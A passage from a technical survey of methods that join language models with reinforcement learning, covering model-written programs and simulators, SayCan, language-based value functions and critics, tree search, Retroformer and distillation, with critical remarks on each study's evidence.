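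The reinforcement-learning methods started from random weights, without the knowledge Gemini had from earlier training. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill chose this comparison to find out how far earlier training can replace interaction. It is a reasonable comparison for an engineer choosing between the two methods. It does not show that writing programs is a more efficient way to learn in general, because the count of interactions leaves out everything Gemini learned beforehand. A comparison with a network already trained on other control tasks would be a fairer test of general efficiency.

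The results are also averages over only three runs, so more runs could change some of the close comparisons. The sixty-fold reduction on the pandemic task is much less likely to be due to chance. On insulin and traffic, PromptPO beat reinforcement learning within a fixed amount of training, and longer training might have closed the gap.

Zhang and colleagues' results make it less likely that PromptPO's success was a fluke. When they withheld the source code, the programs still beat the standard method on 15 of the 16 tasks, again over three runs. But their programs were brittle. When the size of the agent's view changed, four programs that had always navigated small grids successfully misread the new format, and their success rates fell to 11% or less. One revision, with no further practice, brought all four back to at least 98%.

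### Kintsugi: repairing one rule at a time

Rewriting a program can break parts that already worked. In 28% of Ahmed's Atari episodes, the score fell by more than a quarter from the episode before. *Kintsugi* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reduced this risk by storing the policy as a knowledge base of small entries, such as conditions, action rules and ways to recover from errors. A fixed program executes the entries without calling a language model.

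After a failure, a model identifies the part of the policy at fault and proposes a change to it. For example, an agent holding an object might keep trying to put it into a closed cabinet. The repair is a rule to open the cabinet when the agent has reached it with the object and finds it closed. A program checks that the change is well formed, then accepts it only if it helps with the failed tasks, or makes the attempts cleaner, without worsening performance on protected tasks.

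The system started with no rules for ALFWorld, a text game of household jobs, and added 13 in three rounds. After the first round it solved all 41 games about moving objects, after the second all 18 about examining them under a lamp, and after the third all 75 about cleaning, heating or cooling them. The total of 134 games is also the size of the final test, so the system may have used the test games to choose its repairs. If it did, its score of 100% does not show how well the rules work in new games.

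The researchers also gave the finished knowledge bases to a language model, which allows a direct comparison between reading rules and executing them. TextCraft is a game about making items from recipes.

| Use of the rules | ALFWorld | WebShop | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model without the rules | 39.5% | 21% | 53% |
| Language model with the rules in its prompt | 50.0% | 47% | 55% |
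| Language model with tools for consulting the rules | 97.8% | 36% | 97% |
| Program that executes the rules | 100% | 52% | 100% |

On ALFWorld, the rules were good enough for perfect play, yet the model won only half the games with them in its prompt. This is strong evidence that a model can fail to follow adequate written instructions. The format may have lowered its score further, since the rules were meant for a program. TextualRL's instructions, which a model wrote for another model to read, helped far more on the same game.

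Execution helped much less on WebShop, where the agent must match products to requests in ordinary language. The best earlier agent in the comparison scored 51%. Kintsugi also relies on other software to describe the scene and supply basic skills. With that help, it succeeded in 98.3% of 2,500 Meta-World attempts, but it did not learn the motor control.

### Code world models: writing the game instead of the player

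A fixed program can do well in one-player games. In *AutoHarness* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote policies for 16 of them as programs that cost almost nothing to run. *Code Synthesis for Improving Agentic Decision Making* (Murphy, 2026) reports that these programs earned an average reward of 0.870, compared with 0.844 for GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort. GPT-5.2 did better in five games and worse in three, and the other eight were ties.

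Two-player games are harder to play this way because the right move depends on what the opponent might do, so choosing it usually requires search. With a code world model, the language model writes a simulator of the game, and a standard search program uses it to choose moves. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of a game and records of five matches. The model wrote functions for the legal moves, the effect of each move and the end of the game. An automatic test compared their output with the records, and the model corrected any errors. The search program then ran 1,000 simulations before each move.

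The resulting player beat or matched Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its own moves in nine of ten games. The researchers had invented four of the ten. The player beat Gemini in all five games without hidden information. In gin rummy, the simulator still got more than a fifth of test transitions wrong after 500 requests to the model, and the player avoided losing mainly because Gemini played badly.

The model also wrote value functions as code to evaluate positions during the search. The researchers had no correct values to compare these functions with, so they chose the best one by tournament. It helped in a bargaining game but made no noticeable difference in the other games with hidden information.

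A simulator can pass every test and still lack an important rule. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, studied a small war game in which the player with more material wins if the game reaches its move limit. This rule decided 2.5% of random games but about half of games between competent players. If the test consists of *N* random games, the expected harm from a missing rule is

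*loss in play × (1 − r)^N*,

where *r* is the share of random games in which the rule matters. With *r* = 0.025, five games would miss the rule 88% of the time and 100 games would miss it 8% of the time. A player whose simulator lacked the rule scored 40.4% against one with the true rules, when an even match would give about 50%. Showing the language model more examples did not lead it to infer the missing rule. It could translate rules into code reliably, but only if somebody had stated them.

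### Programs that train a network

Weng cannot imagine a Python program without a neural network solving ImageNet, a test of recognising objects in photographs. But an agent that can write and run code can write a program that trains a network. That program describes how to learn the policy, which is stored in the network's weights.

Language models already write several parts of such programs. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes Eureka, in which a model writes a reward function and revises it using statistics from the training that follows. Its reward functions worked better than those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. Lehrach and colleagues used their model-written simulators both for search and for training policies by reinforcement learning. In *From Trainee to Trainer* (2026), a model reviews its own failures after each stage of training and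 redesigns the environment for the next stage, so what it writes affects its own future weights.

The agent in *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) edits the program that trains a neural network. It receives written research instructions, the current program and a log of earlier experiments, and proposes a change to the code. A computer runs the new version for a fixed time and measures how well the trained network predicts data it has not seen. The result goes into the log, and reinforcement learning uses it to improve the agent.

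An agent can store a policy in numbers without using a neural network. Zhang and colleagues' agent had ten recorded runs of HalfCheetah and wrote a program that fitted a statistical model to them, predicting the action from the observed state. The policy scored 41.0, about the same as the recorded runs. Some of these experiments ruled out neural networks (Weng, for example, told Codex not to train one), so their results don't show what the same agents could do if free to choose.

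A policy that seems to need weights can sometimes be written in text as the program that trains it. The rules of chess and the procedure for training AlphaZero take far less space than its weights, so in principle a fairly short program can produce a policy that nobody knows how to write as advice. But because AlphaZero's training took millions of games, a definition of what text can express also has to limit the computation allowed before the first move. For tasks outside a simulator, the program is not enough, because the weights must also store what the agent learns from the world.

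## Joining written reasoning to learned values

A trained network's estimates can also be combined with written reasoning. In the simplest arrangement, a language model suggests useful actions and a value function estimates how likely each is to succeed.

### SayCan: useful and possible

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, built such a system, SayCan, for a one-armed kitchen robot. The robot had a set of trained skills, each with a short description such as "find a sponge". SayCan chooses each step as follows:

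1. Google's PaLM model gives each description a probability of being the right next step.
2. A value function estimates the probability that the skill would succeed in the current situation. It learned this by temporal-difference learning, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.
3. A program multiplies the two probabilities, and the robot carries out the skill with the highest product.
4. The program adds that skill to the plan in the model's context and repeats the process until "done" scores highest.

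Suppose a user has spilled a drink and asks for help. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Situation | Skill | Useful | Would succeed | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sponge in view | Pick up the sponge | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| No sponge in view | Find a sponge | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Sponge in view | Pick up the sponge | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.56 |
| Sponge in view | Find a sponge | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

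An agent that used only the language model would start by reaching for a sponge that isn't there, while one that used only the value function would choose the easiest skill regardless of the user's request.

On 101 instructions, human raters approved 84% of SayCan's plans, compared with 67% of plans made without the value function. The gap was widest on 11 instructions where the right step depended on the robot's situation, such as whether it was already holding a can. SayCan planned 64% of these correctly, compared with 18% without the value function. On instructions that named the object and the destination, both versions scored 93%.

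The robot completed 74% of the instructions. The language model caused about two thirds of the errors, for example by ending the plan after the robot had brought one of two objects. Multiplying usefulness by success rate can also favour an easy skill over the right one. A skill with a usefulness of 0.8 and a success rate of 0.2 scores 0.16, while one with a usefulness of 0.2 and a success rate of 0.9 scores 0.18. Each value covers only the next skill, so nothing in the system estimates whether the whole plan will work.

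### Asking a value network about particular outcomes

In a conversation, an action that is easy to carry out can still be a mistake. In *Planning without Search*, Hong, Dragan and Levine (2025) trained a value function, *Q(s, a, g)*, to estimate the likelihood that an agent in situation *s* will eventually reach outcome *g* if it follows plan *a*.

The network learns from records of past attempts, including bad ones. For each step, the training program picks a later moment in the same attempt and treats it as the outcome, so even a failed attempt provides examples of what its plans led to. A language model summarises the situations and converts the summaries into embeddings, so the value function can be a small network with two hidden layers.

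GPT-4 acts as the agent, with its weights frozen. It proposes a plan and describes two good and two bad outcomes the plan might have. The network estimates the likelihood of each, and GPT-4 may revise the plan after reading the estimates. In one test, GPT-4 had to persuade a sceptical donor, simulated by GPT-3.5, to give to a charity. It first planned to talk about the charity's achievements. The network estimated a 58% chance that the donor would stay unconvinced and an 11% chance that the plan would arouse interest, so GPT-4 decided to answer the donor's doubts with financial reports.

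| Agent | WebShop, success | Avalon, games won | Average donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 27% | 21% | $0.54 |
| One number for overall success | 27% | 25% | $0.53 |
| Estimates for four outcomes | 48% | 47% | $0.87 |

Avalon is a discussion game with hidden roles. The middle row shows the result when Hong and colleagues replaced the four estimates with a single likelihood of success. GPT-4 could infer from a low number that its plan was weak, but not what was wrong with it. GPT-4 only read the number, so this doesn't show that single numbers are useless. The researchers did not test a program that picks the highest-valued of several plans, as SayCan does with skills.

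The design needs a new value function for each kind of task. The network also rates only the outcomes that GPT-4 generates, so it gives no warning of a danger missing from them.

### Values from prompting and search

An agent without a trained value function can ask the language model itself to rate a situation. In *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2024) combined such ratings with the results of complete attempts. Their method, LATS, builds a tree of possible courses of action by repeating six operations:

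1. Selection: starting from the first state, the program follows the branch with the highest *V(s)* + *w*√(ln *N(p)* / *N(s)*). Here *N(s)* is the number of visits to state *s*, *N(p)* is the number of visits to the state before it, and *w* controls how much the search favours rarely visited states.
2. Expansion: the model proposes several actions, and the environment returns the result of each.
3. Evaluation: each new state receives the value λ × *LM(s)* + (1 − λ) × *SC(s)*. *LM* is the model's own rating after seeing the result, *SC* measures how often the model proposed the same action when sampled repeatedly, and λ sets the balance between them.
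4. Simulation: the agent continues from the most promising new state until the attempt ends.
5. Backpropagation: the program averages the final reward into the value of every state on the path.
6. Reflection: after a failure, the model writes a reflection, which enters the context for later attempts and ratings.

Suppose the program has visited one state ten times, moving to A eight times and to B twice, and that A has a value of 0.7 and B has a value of 0.5. If *w* is 1, A scores 1.24 and B scores 1.57, so the program tries B again. Reflexion has no such mechanism for returning to a neglected option.

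With GPT-3.5 on HotpotQA, LATS answered 63% of questions correctly, compared with 51% for Reflexion and 42% for ReAct, even with 250 separate ReAct attempts per question. LATS fell to 37% without the model's ratings and to 58% without its written reflections, so the ratings contributed far more on this test. These agents could find out whether an answer was correct, which many real tasks don't allow. On the HumanEval programming problems, where the agent relied on tests it had written itself, GPT-3.5 still scored higher with LATS (83.8%) than with ReAct (56.9%).

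The search takes a lot of computation, and a small search may achieve little. When Hong, Dragan and Levine ran LATS with GPT-4 on WebShop, it succeeded on 44% of requests with 30 simulations per decision but only 28% with five, about the same as ReAct. LATS also must be able to return to earlier states. Mendes and Ritter (2025), in *Language Models can Self-Improve at State-Value Estimation for Better Search*, point out that on WebShop it has to click "Buy Now" to find out its reward, and that it could not do this 30 times when making real purchases.

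### Learning to look one step ahead

Self-Taught Lookahead, the method that Mendes and Ritter propose, trains a model to rate situations without any rewards. For WebShop, it works as follows:

1. GPT-3.5 proposes actions on 50 practice requests, and a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, rates the pages they lead to.
2. For each page, a program takes the highest rating among the pages one step ahead, multiplied by a discount factor, as an improved value for the current page.
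3. The program writes a training example that contains the best action, the page it led to, the reasons for that page's rating, and the improved value.
4. Fine-tuning trains Llama to produce this text when it sees only the current page.

The trained model writes out a predicted action and its result before it gives a rating, so it looks ahead without visiting the next page. On 500 new requests, its ratings raised the success rate from 26.4% to 36.6%, where a request counted as a success if any of three tries succeeded. The rate was 40.6% when the much larger GPT-4o rated the pages instead. The method cost about 1/37 as much as LATS and visited half as many pages.

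A separate comparison measured the effect of including text in the training. With the untrained model, 30% of requests succeeded. Training it on only the improved numbers gave 34%, and adding the actions and their results gave 32%. Adding the reasons as well gave 42%. Unlike a number recording that one page was promising, a reason may also apply to pages the model has never seen.

The training uses no reward, so the improved values depend entirely on the model's own ratings of later pages. Looking ahead carries those ratings back to earlier pages but cannot correct them, just as working backwards through tic-tac-toe cannot correct a wrong guess about who won a finished game. On WebShop, a second round of training brought no further gain because predicting more than one step ahead was too hard for the model.

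### The Bellman equation in words

All these systems end up with numbers. *Natural Language Reinforcement Learning* makes the value itself a text, which describes how good a situation is and why. It starts from the Bellman equation, the relation on which temporal-difference learning depends:

*V(s)* = E[*r* + γ*V(s′)*]

The value of a state is the reward *r* for the next step plus the value of the following state *s′*, multiplied by the discount factor γ. E stands for the average over everything that might happen next. The language version is

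*V_L(s)* = *G₁*({*G₂*(*d*, *V_L(s′)*)})

where *d* is a description of one possible step and its result. *G₂* and *G₁* are both requests to a language model. *G₂* replaces the addition by combining the description of the step with the evaluation of what follows, and *G₁* replaces the average by summarising the results for all the possible steps.

A corner opening in tic-tac-toe shows the difference. O can secure a draw only by replying in the centre. Suppose O does this half the time, and both sides play perfectly after O's reply. There is no reward before the end of the game, and the discount factor γ is 1.

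| Operation | With numbers | With text |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate what follows | 0 after a centre reply, +1 after any other | "The game is level." / "X can force a win with a fork." |
| Add the step (*G₂*) | 0 + 0 = 0 and 0 + 1 = 1 | "O took the centre, so the game is level." / "O left the centre free, so X can force a win." |
| Combine the possibilities (*G₁*) | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | "A good opening, which wins unless O takes the centre." |

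The text gives the reason, which nobody could recover from the value of 0.5. The value depends on how often each reply occurs, so it would fall to 0.4 if O took the centre 60% of the time, but the text might not change.

The method can also train a model to write these evaluations directly. On a small version of the board game Breakthrough, a trained 8-billion-parameter model identified the side with the advantage more than 85% of the time, while the best model without this training did so 61% of the time. The comparison did not include a network trained to output a numerical evaluation. Choosing between two nearly equal moves also requires a much finer judgement than identifying who is ahead.

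A language model improves the policy by reading the evaluations of several actions and reasoning about which is best. The acting model is then trained to reproduce that reasoning and choice. On tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, the win rate rose from about 0.4 to 0.9, higher than with standard reinforcement learning. However, a 70-billion-parameter model wrote the summaries and chose the improved moves that the 8-billion-parameter player learned from. The reinforcement-learning baseline did not learn from a larger model, so part of the gain may come from copying a stronger one.

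### A critic that predicts in words

To evaluate a situation from experience, the method has to put several attempts into the context together, which becomes impractical as they get longer. Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Language Actor-Critic*, avoid this by training a critic to predict the future from one step at a time. Their language Bellman backup has the same structure as an ordinary temporal-difference update:

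| Step | Ordinary update | Language Bellman backup |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Act | Take action *a* in state *s*, and observe *r* and *s′* | The same |
| 2. Predict from *s′* | Estimate the number *Q(s′, a′)* for the next action *a′* | Write a short summary of what will probably happen |
| 3. Form the target | Calculate *r* + γ*Q(s′, a′)* | Merge *r*, *s′* and the summary into one description, with more emphasis on the near future |
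| 4. Train | Move *Q(s, a)* towards the target | Make the critic more likely to write this description when it sees only *s* and *a* |

The critic learns to write descriptions of different futures with suitable frequencies, rather than averaging them into one text. It can then be prompted to base a critique on several of these descriptions, though in the experiments it used only one.

In a customer-service test, the agent was about to change an order for a customer who had mentioned wanting several exchanges. The rules allowed only one change per order. The critic predicted that a later request would fail, so the agent instead asked first whether the customer wanted to change anything else. A reward given only at the end of the conversation would not have identified this mistake.

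Hong and colleagues prove that the critic ranks actions correctly once its training has converged, but they rely on strong assumptions:

- The expected reward must be a weighted sum of numerical features of the state, *r* = *φ(s)* · *w*.
- Inside the network, merging the texts must have the same effect as the calculation *φ(s)* + γE[*Φ(s′, a′)*], where *Φ* is the network's representation of a state and an action.
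- It must be possible to rank all critiques from worst to best.

Under the second assumption, each backup shrinks the difference between any two candidate versions of *Φ* by at least the factor γ, so repeated backups converge on a single answer, the discounted sum of the features of future states. Multiplying this sum by *w* gives the ordinary value *Q*. Most of the result therefore follows from the assumption, which treats merging texts as the addition in the Bellman equation. The proof also recovers the value by mapping the text back to the representation. This fails if the critic writes the same critique for two actions with different values, and the tic-tac-toe sentence would be the same for 0.4 and 0.5.

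A second theorem states that the policy converges to the best possible one if revising an action never makes it worse. That condition is not enough to guarantee convergence, because a model that always left its action unchanged would meet it and never improve.

### Tests against numerical critics and prompting

The experiments are better evidence than the proof. Hong and colleagues trained two models, Qwen2.5-7B and QwQ-32B, on the guessing game Twenty Questions and on simulated customer service for a shop. PPO is a policy-gradient method with a numerical critic. The fifth row shows a version that samples several actions and trains on the one with the best critique, without revising any.

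| Method | Twenty Questions, 7B | Shop, 7B | Twenty Questions, 32B | Shop, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 17.2% | 31% | 24.0% | 52% |
| GRPO | 18.4% | 32% | 25.6% | 49% |
| Self-Distill | 10.4% | 24% | 26.8% | 35% |
| Natural Language Reinforcement Learning | 25.8% | 25% | 31.8% | 44% |
| Language critic, choosing among actions | 24.2% | 29% | 31.4% | 51% |
| Language critic, revising actions | 26.0% | 42% | 32.1% | 56% |

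With ReAct prompting and no further training, GPT-5 scored 30.2% on Twenty Questions and 44% on the shop tasks. On the shop tasks, the language critic's lead over PPO and GRPO shrank from 10 or 11 points with the 7B model to 4 to 7 points with the 32B model. On Twenty Questions, the lead was 6 to 9 points with both models. On mathematics problems, where the agent acts only once, PPO with the 32B model scored 73.4% and the language critic 72.7%.

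The researchers also tested how well the critics predicted success, using a second model to convert each written critique into a probability. For the shop tasks, these probabilities explained 33% of the variation in results, compared with 18% for an untrained language critic and 41% for a critic trained to output a number. The numerical critic predicted success better, even though the written critiques led to better-trained agents. At least for the smaller model, this may be because revising an action after reading the critique worked better than choosing the best-rated action (42% versus 29% on the shop tasks in the table).

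Unlike GRPO, the language critic can learn from a task even when every attempt fails, because a critique of a failure can still suggest a better action. The method also reuses old attempts, so on customer service tasks it needed up to nine times fewer samples than PPO or GRPO for the same number of training steps. It depends on the underlying model to predict plausible outcomes and revise its actions sensibly, and Hong and colleagues expect it to fail on tasks too complex for the model to do so.

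### A trained writer of reflections

Reflexion never checks which kinds of reflection lead to better attempts. Yao, Heinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Retroformer*, added that check by training the model that writes the reflections. The acting model, GPT-3 or GPT-4, stays frozen. If *Gᵢ* is the total reward for attempt *i*, the reflection written after that attempt earns

*Gᵢ₊₁* − *Gᵢ*.

If the score rises from 0.2 to 0.7 on the next attempt, the reflection's reward is 0.5. PPO then makes the reflecting model more likely to write high-reward reflections, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

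In one example, the correct answer was a spin-off series, but the agent gave both the original and the spin-off. The untrained model's reflection mostly repeated the failed plan, while the trained model's directed the agent back to the spin-off.

| GPT-4 as the actor, after four retries | Reflexion | Retroformer |
|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | 52% | 54% |
| ALFWorld | 85% | 100% |
| WebShop | 44% | 46% |

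On ALFWorld, the system reached 98% after a single retry, compared with 81% for Reflexion. Training the reflecting model involved adjusting only about two million parameters. The system also sampled several reflections and used a learned scoring model to choose one, so part of the gain may come from this selection.

The reward depends only on the next attempt at the same task, so a note that the lamp is on desk 1 can receive as much reward as a rule that would help in every room. The reflecting model's skill at diagnosing failures, which is in its weights, is what transfers to new tasks. That skill helps little on WebShop, where the main difficulty is still exploration.

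### Moving lessons from text into weights

A lesson can also start as text and end up in the acting model's weights. The model first acts with the lesson in its context, and training then teaches it to act the same way without the lesson. This is called distillation, and Agent-Reflex used it for its recovery rules. The language critic's training includes the same step. If *a* is the agent's first action in state *s* and *a*′ is its revision after reading the critique, training minimises

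−log π(*a*′ | *s*),

which makes the revised action more likely when the model sees only *s*. With reasoning models, a further prompt first rewrites the reasoning behind the revision to remove references to the critique. Without this, the model would learn to mention a text that it will not have.

Self-Distill, in the table above, leaves out the critic. Hong and colleagues adapted it from 2026 work by Jonas Hübotter's team. The model revises its action after reading four complete attempts, and is again trained to produce the revision directly. On the mathematics problems, this gave the 7B model its best score, 57.1%, against 56.2% with the language critic. But on Twenty Questions the model scored 10.4%, below the 12.6% it reached by training on its own successful games. Raw attempts may be enough to correct a single answer but not a long exchange, which needs a diagnosis of which step to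 change.

Distillation frees the context for new lessons. It also changes the model that reads the text, so advice that was useless before training may become usable afterwards. But once a lesson is in the weights, people can no longer read or delete it in a file, and further training can overwrite it. Hong and colleagues had to guard against such forgetting in longer training runs. Their comparison leaves out an untrained 7B or 32B model that reads a trained critic's advice before each action, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement required changing the acting model's weights.
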